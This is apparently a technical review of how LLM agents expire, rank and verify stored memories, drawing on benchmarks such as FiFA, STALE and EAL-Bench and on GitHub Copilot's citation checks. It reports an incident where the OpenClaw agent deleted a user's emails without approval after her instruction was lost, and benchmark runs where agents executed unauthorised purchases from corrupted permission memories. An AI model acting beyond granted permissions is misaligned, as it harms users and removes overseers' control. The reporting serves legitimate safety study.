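With κ below 1, the score drops quickly at first and then levels off. A κ of 0.5 gives the exponential in the square root of time, one of the four curves that fitted human forgetting best. With κ above 1, the score stays high for a while and then drops sharply, and the schedule becomes more like a fixed lifetime as κ increases.

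If the score represents the chance that a fact is still true, the shape parameter κ should match how that fact changes. It should be 1 for a fact that is equally likely to change on any day, below 1 for facts that change most often when they are new, and above 1 for facts that go out of date on a rough schedule.

Lam and colleagues propose pruning or archiving every entry whose score falls below a single freshness threshold. The proposal is part of a conceptual framework, and they don't test it. A single threshold works only if η and κ differ by kind of entry, because otherwise a server address and a user's mother tongue would decay on the same schedule.

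### Does the score beat random deletion?

A retention score is worth the trouble if it picks better entries to delete than chance would. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, is one of the few works to have made that comparison. Its benchmark, FiFA, puts 15 simulated agents through social gatherings, joint projects and similar scenarios, and limits their memory to between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. When a store exceeds its limit, a policy decides what to drop. The policy called Priority Decay scores each entry as

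α × type weight + β × recency + γ × frequency

and drops the entries with the lowest score per token. The hybrid policy starts with old entries, then merges similar ones, and then drops the least important.

| Policy | Composite score | Coherence | Goals completed | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.935 |
| Oldest first | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.061 | 0.941 |
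| Priority Decay | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.825 |
| Least recently used first | 0.590 | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.887 |
| Hybrid | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.069 | 0.730 |

Random deletion had the best scores for coherence, completed goals and the composite. Its lead over Priority Decay on the first two is within the margin of error, which suggests that Priority Decay did no better than random deletion while using more resources. Alqithami attributes part of the result to the composite score, which rewards policies that use few resources and measures social recall only on the references that an agent chooses to make. But those flaws don't affect the coherence and goal scores. All the policies completed fewer than 8% of the goals, so it is hard to tell them apart on that measure.

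The abstract of the same work gives the hybrid policy a composite score of about 0.911 and calls it the best, but the policy comes last in the results table. Applying the published weighting formula to the table's component scores again gives 0.589, so the lower figure is the one to use. Lam and colleagues cite the benchmark more favorably, as evidence that policies such as Priority Decay preserve coherence without sacrificing function.

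Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, published in August, tested deletion on a much larger store. They fed 500 long chat histories into one graph of 27,021 nodes, where each node holds a person, a preference, an event or the like. Each node's score is

0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × connections + 0.20 × newness.

Recency halves every 90 days after the last access, and newness halves every 1,000 conversation turns after creation. Deleting every node scoring below 0.10 removed 9.8% of the nodes and 9.5% of the stored bytes. The F1 score of the answers barely changed, from 0.292 to 0.293. A language model judge marked 30.0% of the answers correct before the deletion and 28.4% after it. The 95% interval for that change is −3.8 to +0.6 percentage points.

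The experiment shows that one can delete a tenth of such a store with little loss of accuracy, but not that the score is a good way to choose which nodes to delete. If each correct answer depended on a single node, deleting 9.8% of the nodes at random would lose about 9.8% of the 30 points, or 2.9 points, which is inside the interval. Rusu and colleagues acknowledge this and list a random-deletion control first among their suggestions for further work. They also fixed the weights in advance and tried only one threshold.

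*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, September 2026) reports the strongest results, using a method with no decay. The system keeps every observation in an archive and, when a question arrives, decides which facts the answering model may see. A language model sorts the relevant facts into slots such as "Mira, employer". If a newer fact fills the same slot, the system withholds the older one when the question is about the present, but can still retrieve it for a question about Mira's previous job.

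With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, letting the superseded facts through lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 68.6% on questions about a long conversation, from 93.6% to 60.3% on questions about updated facts, and from 74.0% to 51.0% on questions that combine several revised facts. These losses come from old values competing with new ones, not from the age of the store. In another variant, Li and Li hid the question from the model that sorts the facts, so it had to predict which facts would be needed. Accuracy fell by 11.5 to 18.0 points. Any rule that deletes entries ahead of time has the same limitation.

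The sorting model reads the stored history for each question, and the limit of 2,048 tokens applies only to the evidence it passes on. An agent that has thousands of entries and makes hundreds of decisions a day needs a first filter that uses less compute, and a decay score is one candidate.

The best case for decay itself is in *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026). Its system is modelled on the western scrub jay, which remembers what food it hid, where and when. The software estimates how perishable each entry is from its type of content and fades it accordingly. On one benchmark it was the only retrieval-based system to score clearly above zero on a measure called GenGap, at 0.108. Removing the decay made that score 5.7 times smaller, so decay did matter in this system, which fades perishable and lasting facts at different rates.

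### Odds of need and odds of truth

*On the time course of short-term forgetting* summarises an idea of the psychologists Anderson and Schooler, that people forget a thing as the odds of meeting it again fall. On this view, forgetting is a sensible way to sort memories by likely use, which applies in part to agents. They can store everything cheaply, but the prompt has limited room and a search returns only a few entries, so it makes sense to put the entries most likely to be needed first.

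This argument supports ranking entries but not deleting them, because a low-ranked entry takes up no room in the prompt. Deleting an entry requires a separate reason, such as privacy or the risk that someone will misuse it.

The argument also covers only the odds that the agent will need an entry, not the odds that the entry is still true, and the two often differ. The agent will certainly need the address of the staging database at the next release, but the address may have changed yesterday. The migration lesson will probably stay true for years, but the agent may not need it before the autumn. A single score that fades with time and recovers with use rates the address high and the lesson low, even though the address can do harm if it is out of date.

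An agent recalling a memory is decent evidence that the memory is needed, but no evidence that it is true. A decay schedule should therefore keep two scores for each entry. One estimates how likely the entry is to be needed, and decays from the time it was last used. The other estimates how likely the entry is to be true, and decays from the time it was last checked against its source. The need score determines how high the entry ranks, and the truth score determines whether the agent may act on it without checking again.

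The benchmarks used to test decay provide little evidence about the second number. In LoCoMo, LTI-Bench and similar sets, a fact changes only when somebody mentions the change in the conversation, so a system that handles replacement well gets full marks. They leave out unmentioned changes, such as a staging database moving to another server, where a system has little but the age of the entry to go on. These benchmarks may therefore understate the value of a truth clock.

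They also count every wrong answer the same. Forgetting a user's favourite restaurant counts as one error, and so does forgetting which order of steps took the checkout down. The systems only answer questions, so a mistake never causes a failed release or damage that needs repair. Even the count of wrong answers can mislead. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduced an accuracy score that accounts for outdated memories, and found that agents relied on them substantially in ways the standard score doesn't capture. As histories grew longer and facts changed more often, 11 of the 14 models and agents tested got worse. MemoBase, a memory system, fell from 68.9 to 45.6.

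### Choosing a half-life

The published half-lives differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| System | Half-life | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 0.7 days × S, with t in days | A starting strength of 1, chosen for simplicity |
| *Generative Agents* | 5.8 days of game time | A constant of 0.995 per hour |
| FadeMem | 5.0 or 11.3 days at zero importance | A base rate meant to resemble human short-term memory |
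| *Selective Forgetting* | 90 days | The 33-month span of the test conversations |

None of these numbers was measured on an agent doing a job. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer, with a test of a memory system on 13,127 real issue reports from the VS Code project. The best half-life was about 29 days, much longer than human memory would suggest. The paper's explanation is that half-life follows the rhythm of the domain. Forgetting and consolidation together made the store 58% smaller, and the precision of what it kept was 97.2%, against 75.4% for keeping everything. This measure doesn't count the useful events that the system discarded. The reports also cover only three months, so the data can't show the value of a lesson needed twice a year.

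An operator can use the agent's log to measure, for each kind of entry, how many days pass between one use and the next. If 99 of 100 such gaps for project conventions are shorter than 45 days, an entry that has been idle for longer is probably no longer needed, so 45 days without use is a reasonable point for its score to reach the threshold. The log has to come from a period in which the software deletes nothing. Otherwise entries with long gaps are deleted before their next use, and the measurement will seem to confirm whatever lifetime was already in force.

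Sorting entries into a few kinds is more useful than a complex formula for each entry. *EvolveMem* (2026), in which a language model tunes the settings of a memory system, allows a different half-life, or no decay, for each category of question. Predicting a separate decay rate for each entry has not yet helped. *CAMeR* (2026) trained a small neural network to do this, and it did not beat a fixed factor of 0.99. The network could only predict factors from 0.80 to 0.99, so it could not learn to make entries last longer than the fixed factor did, even if that would have worked better.

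### Choosing a threshold

Under exponential decay, a memory is deleted after H × log2(1/θ), where H is the half-life and θ is the deletion threshold. A threshold of 0.10 gives 3.3 half-lives, 0.05 gives 4.3, and 0.01 gives 6.6. With a threshold of 0.05, keeping project conventions for 45 days requires a half-life of about 10 days. Keeping a lesson for 360 days, enough for a 180-day gap plus an equal margin, requires about 83 days. For the power-type curve, the time until deletion is H × (1/θ − 1), so a threshold of 0.05 gives 19 half-lives. Switching from the exponential to this curve without adjusting the threshold or half-life therefore makes a memory last more than four times as long.

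The formula also shows that half-life and threshold act as a single setting for deletion. A half-life of 7 days with a threshold of 0.05 and a half-life of 30 days with a threshold of 0.5 both remove an entry after about 30 days. If the score depends only on age, the schedule is equivalent to a fixed lifetime. Decay adds something beyond that only if the score also affects ranking before deletion or includes other signals.

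If the score includes other signals, the operator should check that an entry's score can still fall below the threshold. In the score used by Rusu and colleagues, connections have a weight of 0.20. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, a node with more than half of the maximum for connections gets more than 0.10 from them, so it never falls below the 0.10 threshold, even if the agent never reads it again. A node without connections that the agent never uses again stays above 0.10 for at least 163 days on recency alone. An operator who has promised to remove old entries also needs to set a maximum age, because a sum of signals can't guarantee their removal.

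When decay is used for ranking, age can outweigh relevance. Suppose the software multiplies relevance by an exponential with a 7-day half-life. An entry with a relevance of 0.9 falls behind a new entry with a relevance of 0.6 after about four days. A high enough floor under the decay factor prevents this. With a floor of 0.7, the older entry's score never drops below 0.63, so it stays ahead. Mem0's floor of 0.3 is too low to keep it ahead.

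The truth score needs a far stricter limit than the deletion thresholds above. By the previous section's rule for unchecked entries, the limit is 0.9 if a wrong entry does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. An agent that trusted the address until its score fell to 0.05 would end up acting on an entry with a 95% chance of being wrong.

Past that limit, the agent should check the configuration file before using the address. The entry is still worth keeping because it names the file and the line.

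## Checking remembered facts about the environment

Suppose a deployment agent records on 31 March that the orders table has a column named customer_ref, and a developer renames the column that evening. The agent also has an entry from 2 March about the compiler version the build needs, which is still correct because the build hasn't changed since. A shared lifetime short enough to remove the column name by the next morning would have removed the compiler entry weeks earlier.

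The staleness formula uses age only to estimate how many entries of one kind have gone stale. Age is a weak guide to whether an entry about a particular file path, setting or tool is still correct, because these can change at any time and the entry itself gives no hint. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) gives the example of a note that the data loader is in utils/loader.py. After programmers reorganise the code, the note is unchanged and search still ranks it highly, so the agent acts on it with confidence and may call code that no longer exists.

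Programmers work on parallel copies of the code, called branches, so a fact can be true on one branch and false on another at the same time. GitHub points out that a logging convention an agent saw on one branch may never reach the others. An expiry date can't determine whether such an entry holds for the branch the agent is working on.

### Three remedies and what they cost

A short lifetime makes an entry expire before it is likely to be wrong. Invalidation stops an entry from being used when its source changes, whatever its age. A check before use compares an entry with its source just before the agent relies on it.

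A lifetime takes almost no work to run but discards many entries that are still true. Invalidation takes some work each time the source changes, and somebody has to connect the source to the memory store. A check takes some work each time the agent uses the entry, and the entry has to name a source that the agent can reach. If an agent uses a database schema 200 times a day and the schema changes twice a month, checking every time takes about 6,000 look-ups a month, while invalidation takes two updates. For an agent that opens an old repository twice a year, checking takes far less work than tracking every change in between. A short lifetime suits facts that have no reachable source, and a long one can serve as a backup for the other two methods.

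Checking an entry pays when

P × E > K,

where P is the chance that the entry is stale, E is the cost of an error and K is the cost of the check. E is the difference between acting on the wrong value and acting on the right one, which is B + C in the terms used for fixed lifetimes. If the check shows only that the entry is out of date, without giving the new value, E is just C.

Suppose the agent needs five seconds to read line 14 of deploy/staging.yaml, and testing a release against the wrong database wastes an hour. The check is worth making once P, the probability that the remembered fact has changed, exceeds 0.14%. If the fact lasts 60 days on average, P reaches that level after two hours. Now suppose the agent can confirm a build rule only by running a ten-minute build, and a wrong rule also wastes an hour. This check is worth making once P exceeds 17%, which takes about 11 days for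 a rule with the same average lifetime. So when the check is a quick file read, the agent should almost always make it, even though P is difficult to estimate.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar rule in its prompt. *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex source code, includes a February 2026 change that tells the model to weigh the risk that a remembered fact is out of date against the effort of verifying it. The model should check local facts that are easy to verify. Otherwise, it may answer from an older memory if it shows where the answer came from. The change also strengthens the instruction to correct the stored entry in the same turn, because correcting only the answer would leave the outdated detail in memory for the next session.

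A well-written entry makes K smaller, for example by naming the file so that the agent doesn't have to search for it. Line numbers go out of date sooner than names. *staleness management*, a practitioner's guide to working with Claude, describes an entry that places a function at line 142 when the function may since have moved to line 189. If the entry also gave the function's name, it would still help the agent find the function after the move.

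However, a check can miss an error if its source is also out of date. If the operators move the staging database and forget to edit staging.yaml, the file and the entry will agree, but both will be wrong. Before an expensive or irreversible step, the agent should check the environment directly, for instance by reading an environment label stored in the database.

### Invalidation by new statements

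Most memory products that invalidate entries do so in response to new statements, without monitoring the source. According to *PROJECTMEM* (2026), Mem0 uses a model to choose between adding the new fact, changing an old entry and removing one, while Zep marks a fact as no longer valid once its model finds a conflict with later information. Both therefore work only if the new value reaches the memory store and the model identifies what it replaces.

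*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval of the current value of 468 Wikidata facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rides for. When the store kept every version, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated one first for 53.0% of the questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 92.5%. But the old version remained in the results, and one of the two models tested answered worse with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones.

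A store that matched exact names and overwrote the old statement ranked the current value first for 97.2% of questions and never returned old and new versions together. When later statements used short forms instead of full names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, that figure fell to 16.9% because the store no longer matched statements about the same fact. Matching by text similarity, the usual method in memory products, fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. The deployment agent could easily have the same problem if its notes use "db-2", "the staging database" and "the test server" for the same thing. Giving each fact a fixed label, such as the file path plus the name of the setting, avoids most of this problem.

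Marking the old version as invalid instead of overwriting it preserves the history, but it helps only if searches take the mark into account. Murshed found that Graphiti, the open-source graph software behind Zep, marks outdated facts but that its default search ignores the marks. An operator who relies on invalidation should test it by changing a fact and checking whether the old version still reaches the prompt.

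*Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026) uses 130 single-value changes from real GitHub fixes, including renamed functions, moved web addresses and new version numbers. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 36.1% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 37.7% of the time when a second model re-ranked the results. A store that replaced the old value cut these errors to about zero.

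Yadav works for the company that makes that store, and the test kept only the changes that the company's software could parse, about 18% of the 707 issues examined. Many of the others altered several files or the program's logic, so there was no single old value to replace. The near-zero figure therefore applies only to the simpler cases. Yadav also found a bug worth checking for in other products. The store ignored case and punctuation when it compared values, so it treated a change from /API to /api as no change and kept the old path.

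### Invalidation by changes in the source

In both experiments the store received the new value. But nobody told the deployment agent about the move to db-5, so detecting it requires software that monitors the source.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) checks remembered facts using hashes, short fingerprints computed from a piece of content. When an agent verifies a claim, the system saves it with a hash of the exact content the agent checked. If that content later changes, the hash no longer matches and the system withdraws the claim.

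Hashing whole files can produce many false warnings. Hsu and colleagues generated seven software projects with 96 behaviours each, then changed the code that these behaviours relied on. The changes affected about 17 behaviours per project, but a rule that invalidated every claim about a changed file flagged about 88, so four in five of its warnings were false. EA-Graph instead hashes single settings and table entries, and follows references to the place that sets the value. If line 14 of staging.yaml only points to a variable in another file, a hash of line 14 would stay the same after the move to db-5.

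The benefit depended on the model. In all seven projects, agents running Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, were better at judging which old claims were still true when they had hashed claims instead of prose notes. The larger Sonnet made no mistakes with hashed claims, but it often made none without them either. The projects were artificial, and the study did not measure whether the method saves time.

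The idea behind *EA-Graph*, a research system, also works as a simple gate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that compares a file with the version the system indexed and withholds the text if the two differ. Comparing commits, the saved versions of a repository, isn't enough because two agents can start from the same commit and then make different uncommitted edits. Hashing every file for every query may take too much computation in a large repository, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests periodically comparing the indexed versions with the actual files, though it found no evidence in favour of any particular interval.

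Tool behaviour is harder to monitor because it often changes on somebody else's server. Daniel Vaughan's *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) discusses agents that save the fix for an outside service's error, such as a badly formatted field, and reuse it in later sessions. When the data on the server changes, the saved fix may address a rule that no longer exists, which Vaughan considers worse than having no fix. If a tool reports a version number, the agent can store it with the entry and distrust the entry when the number changes.

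### How GitHub Copilot checks its memories

GitHub first considered a background service that would merge Copilot's duplicate memories, settle conflicts, track branches and expire old information. It decided to try a simpler approach because the service would have added engineering work and model costs, and agents would still have had to check each memory against their own branch when they read it. GitHub reasons that facts are hard to find but easy to verify.

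An agent that learns something useful saves it with citations to the lines of code that support it. When a new session starts, the software puts the repository's most recent memories into the prompt, along with an instruction to check the cited lines on the current branch before applying any of them. The prompt also encourages the agent to store a corrected version if the code contradicts a memory or the cited lines don't exist, and to store a useful memory again if the cited code still supports it. Storing it again renews its timestamp. In GitHub's tests, these checks caused no significant delay.

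When the feature entered public preview, GitHub announced that memories expire automatically after 28 days, but its current documentation applies the limit only to unused memories. A build rule that agents need every day would disappear after four weeks under the first version, but could last for years under the second. The software may not have changed much, though. Storing a memory again gives it a new timestamp, so even a flat limit would preserve memories that agents keep confirming.

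A timer that restarts only after a successful check, like Copilot's, is much safer than one that restarts on every read. But if the prompt includes only the most recent memories, every renewal moves an entry up the list and pushes others down, so a true but rarely needed entry can drop out of the prompt before its 28 days are over.

Since May 2026, administrators have been able to disable Copilot's memory for a repository, which stops Copilot from storing or reading facts about it. Disabling memory does not delete facts that Copilot has already stored, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

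GitHub tested the checks by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In every case the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory. These errors were fairly crude. A false memory would be harder to catch if the line it cited were unchanged but another file now overrode it. GitHub reports no test of that kind.

A second test used a memory store filled with entries from older tasks, with a larger share than usual from abandoned branches. With these memories, the precision of Copilot's code reviewer (the share of its comments that were right) rose by 3%, and its recall (the share of real problems it found) rose by 4%.

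The strongest evidence comes from A/B tests on developers at work, who merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. They gave positive feedback on 77% of the code reviewer's comments when it had memory and 75% when it did not. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

But these tests compared memory with no memory, so they don't show whether expiry helped. The gain could come entirely from the saved facts and the citation checks, and Copilot might have done just as well, or better, if it had kept every entry. To measure the effect of the 28-day rule, GitHub would need to compare two groups with the same memories and citation checks, and delete unused entries in only one. Because agents check citations before they use a memory, old entries should do little harm, and the rule may mainly reduce clutter.

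### Which entries an agent chooses to check

Copilot prompts its agent to check every memory it applies. An agent with hundreds of relevant memories, or with slow checks, has to choose which ones to check, and it may choose badly.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short memories from earlier work and let them look up the original records behind two. One memory stated that a targeted discount had driven customers away and that nobody should repeat it. A newer record had withdrawn that conclusion, but an agent could learn this only by looking up that memory's source. Later a competitor cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

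In the main run, the agents looked up the discount's record in 20.1% of cases, and 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated warning. When they did look it up, they followed the current record every time. When Nakayashiki used one of the same two look-ups for the discount, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The result held across 16 models. When Nakayashiki removed the warning from the memory's text, the agents looked up the same record in 66.9% of cases, although the experiment doesn't show why the wording made such a large difference.

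Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory made no material difference. A one-sentence instruction to give priority to memories that state a limit on something the agents are considering brought nearly all decisions into line with the current record. However, that scenario favoured the rule because the outdated limit applied to the tempting option. With four look-ups instead of two, agents checked the right record in 88.7% of cases without help.

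Most of the trouble came from checking too rarely, so the software should run the quick checks automatically whenever it retrieves an entry. The model should use its limited attention for more demanding checks on the entries that would change its decision if they were wrong.

### Whether models notice stale facts on their own

If a system doesn't check its memories, it depends on the model to detect when one is out of date. *STALE* tests this ability with 400 scenarios, each hidden in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation, where a later remark implies that an earlier memory is no longer true without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg months later.

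The benchmark has three questions for each scenario. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. A question with a false premise assumes the user does, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. A practical request asks for this week's commuting plan without mentioning either fact. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, averaged over scenarios where the remark concerns the same fact and scenarios where it affects the fact indirectly.

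| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 6.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
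| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the plain models, but it still usually accepted a false premise. This is a serious weakness for agents, because instructions are full of premises. When a developer writes "run the tests on db-2", the request itself contains the stale fact.

Google, OpenAI and others have since released stronger models, so current models may score higher. The memory products all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, which accounts for part of their low scores. Some of the benchmark's expected answers are also debatable. In one example, the user finds a scorpion in a boot, and the system is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland.

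The results for LightMem, the best of the existing memory products, suggest that finding the new information is not the main problem. Its search returned the new remark for 77.5% of the questions with a false premise, but 99.0% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. When LightMem saved a new remark, the old memory was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

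CUPMEM, a prototype from the same work, makes this judgement when the new remark arrives. A model checks the old entries in the same category and any other category the change might affect, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. The answering model may then treat only active entries as current. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gain on false premises. On practical requests, which are closest to an agent's work, it reached only 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. Its categories also describe people's lives, so a software team would have to write its own to ensure, for example, that a new database server puts the saved connection settings in doubt.

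Models make mistakes even when the prompt contains both the obsolete and current values and a clear rule for choosing between them. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements per question and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5, a small model from Alibaba, and to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3. In every error, the model gave the obsolete value.

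The drop may not be the same size for server names, because the benchmark invents its updates, so the obsolete value is often what the model learned in training. In one question, the "current" author of *The Marriage of Figaro* is Thomas Kyd and the obsolete one is Beaumarchais, who really wrote it. A model has not learned a value for db-2 in training. Still, the experiment is a good reason to keep obsolete versions out of the prompt unless the task is about the past.

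Agents that carry out tasks show the same weakness. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, ran 23,440 simulated sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, the agent needs the latest value of a fact that a user stated in one session and revised in another. Agents whose memory used similarity search succeeded in 30% to 95% of these tasks, depending on the model and the domain. Agents whose memory overwrote old values, in a table of facts or in a summary that a model rewrote after every session, succeeded in 70% to 100%. With GPT-4.1 mini, similarity search returned the correct value in 55 tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

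Mishra and Mishra also deliberately corrupted the memory in the customer support tasks. When they made 30% of the records outdated, the success rate fell by 25 percentage points for a store that combined the table of facts with similarity search. This was the only loss that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The table of facts alone lost 20 points, but that result is less certain. It had lost at most 5 points when simple text patterns extracted the facts, because the patterns rejected corrupted records that a language model accepted. Overwriting therefore protects an agent from old values already in the store, but not from an outdated record that arrives late and looks new. Comparing each value with its source before saving it would help with both problems.

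The two studies used small models or a few simulated domains, but their findings agree with the main point of *STALE*, that a developer should not rely on the model to separate current values from outdated ones when the software can do it first.

### Facts with no source to check

Suppose Dana mentions in a chat that the European team uses the staging database on Thursday afternoons. No file records this, so the agent has no file to check it against, and the memory store won't be notified if the arrangement ends.

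Products now save many entries like this. In May 2026, Copilot began storing preferences that users state or imply (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). The citations for these entries may include the user's own words. According to GitHub, Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. Models' scores on *STALE* are a reason not to rely on that judgment when a mistake would have serious consequences.

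The agent can still ask the person, which is a check with a higher K. If a question takes a minute of Dana's time and a load test on a Thursday could ruin an afternoon's work for five people, asking is worthwhile even when P is below 1%. If the entry is about the format of a weekly report, the agent should use it and mention that it is following an earlier preference, so that the user can correct it. Each such entry needs the exact words, the speaker, the date and any end date the speaker gave. It also needs a lifetime, since its age is the only remaining evidence that it may be stale.

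Sometimes a source exists but the agent can't reach it. *EA-Graph* marks a claim as unprovable if the content behind it has changed and the agent can't obtain the new version. The agent keeps the last verified value and reports that it can't confirm it. CUPMEM's "unknown" mark has a similar purpose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise prefers a visible gap to a fluent answer based on an obsolete interface.

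Such caution can make an agent fail tasks. Mishra and Mishra gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the full transcripts of earlier customer support sessions, and it succeeded in 75% of the tasks with revised facts, while the three models in the main experiment succeeded in all of them. Opus remembered the agreed refund and quoted it, but noted that the amount traced back only to its own messages repeating the user's claim, and asked for a supervisor to confirm it. Mishra and Mishra call this arguably correct for a real deployment, since a customer who revises a refund from one session to the next looks much like a fraudster.

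The transcripts also show how an unsupported remark can come to look well supported. The agent repeats it in a reply, saves the reply, and later finds two entries that agree. An entry based on a remark should therefore get a new date only when the speaker, or someone else who would know, confirms the remark.

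## Expiring permissions without losing prohibitions

The deployment agent's entry about the payment service permits restarts but prohibits them during quarter-end billing. If the agent forgets the permission, it has to ask Dana before the next restart, which takes a minute. If it forgets only the prohibition, it may restart the service in the middle of a billing run without asking anybody. Forgetting that a permission was revoked is just as dangerous, because the agent goes back to acting on the old permission.

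The harm from losing a prohibition depends on what the agent does when its memory contains no rule. An agent that acts only with recorded permission will ask for permission if its memory is empty. But many agents can log in to a system and will use it in whatever way seems to help with the task unless an instruction forbids it. For these agents, a prohibition may be the only limit on an action.

An agent that worked this way deleted many emails in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, had asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing without approval. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox filled the model's context, so the software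 compressed the conversation and lost Yue's instruction. Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, reported that the agent deleted more than two hundred messages, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that it deleted the whole inbox.

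No expiry rule was involved, and the diagnosis is Yue's. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and may have missed one. But if the diagnosis is right, the compression removed the limit on the agent's access and left the access in place. An expiry rule that covers the memory store but not the agent's logins can do the same. Afterwards the agent told Yue that it had written the approval rule into memory as a hard rule. That protects the rule from the next compression, but a store that deletes unread entries could still remove it.

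### A grant that outlives its amendment

Cerruti and colleagues built EAL-Bench, a test of how well agents' memories preserve permissions. In one case, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a vendor called TableWorks, for up to $6,000, and later narrows the permission to lunches.

Suppose a purchasing agent saves a grant of permission and an amendment to it as two separate entries. Each entry expires after 30 days, but reading it restarts the clock. The agent orders lunches every week, and each time it searches for permission to buy them. The search returns the grant, which mentions lunches, but misses the amendment, which mentions only coffee.

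| Date | Event | Grant expires | Amendment expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The agent saves the grant for lunches and coffee | 1 July | |
| 8 June | It orders lunches and reads the grant | 8 July | |
| 10 June | It saves the amendment removing coffee | 8 July | 10 July |
| 6 July | It orders lunches and reads the grant | 5 August | 10 July |
| 13 July | It orders lunches and reads the grant | 12 August | already gone |

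When somebody asks for coffee on 14 July, the store contains only the grant for lunches and coffee, so the agent places the order.

The amendment expired because nobody had asked for coffee, so the agent had not read it. An agent rarely reads a prohibition that people respect, so a rule that deletes unread entries tends to remove the prohibitions that are working. If coffee requests come at random, once every 60 days on average, there is a 61% chance that the amendment expires before the first one.

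If use had not refreshed the entries' expiry dates, the 30-day lifetime would have been safe. The grant would have expired on 1 July and the amendment on 10 July, because an amendment is always newer than the grant it changes. A decay schedule that raises an entry's score each time the agent reads it can also make an amendment expire before its grant. Even without refresh, equal lifetimes don't protect a prohibition that is older than the permission it limits. If the company bans alcohol orders in May and approves a general catering budget in June, the ban expires a month before the budget.

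### What agents do with a wrong permission

In EAL-Bench, a writer model reads messages in which people grant, narrow and withdraw permissions, and keeps a memory of them. An executor model sees only that memory and decides whether to carry out a request. Ordinary code keeps a hidden ledger of what is really permitted. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the category of a purchase, so that one is permitted and the other is not. Cerruti and colleagues tested seven writers and two executors on purchasing, security incidents and trading. Neither executor had made mistakes when working from correct memories.

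In the TableWorks case, after the approver has removed coffee, a record in the company's business software lists the vendor under lunches and reception refreshments. The record doesn't grant any permission, but the writer added its category to the stored permission, and the executor then placed a $6,000 order for refreshments.

Errors like this were common when the writer kept structured records and updated them after each batch of messages without seeing earlier batches again. In trading, the memory wrongly showed 45.4% of the unauthorised requests as permitted, compared with 25.9% in purchasing and 10.5% in security. When the memory contained a false permission, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with an exact one and changed nothing else, the executor carried out the unauthorised request in 1 of 390 trials. Swapping one executor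 for the other changed the rates by less than a percentage point, so using a more careful model as the executor offers little protection.

The errors had two main causes. In purchasing and trading, writers mostly treated a remark or record that had no authority as a change of permission. In security, writers' updates often failed a format check, and the system then kept the previous version of the memory, including any permission the update should have withdrawn.

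EAL-Bench tests faulty updating, not expiry, so applying its results to expiry is an inference. But a failed update and an expired amendment both leave a grant in memory without its later limit, and the executor can't tell which happened. Agents would therefore probably act almost every time on a grant whose amendment has expired. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often expiry would produce such a memory.

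### Repairing the memory, and what strict defences block

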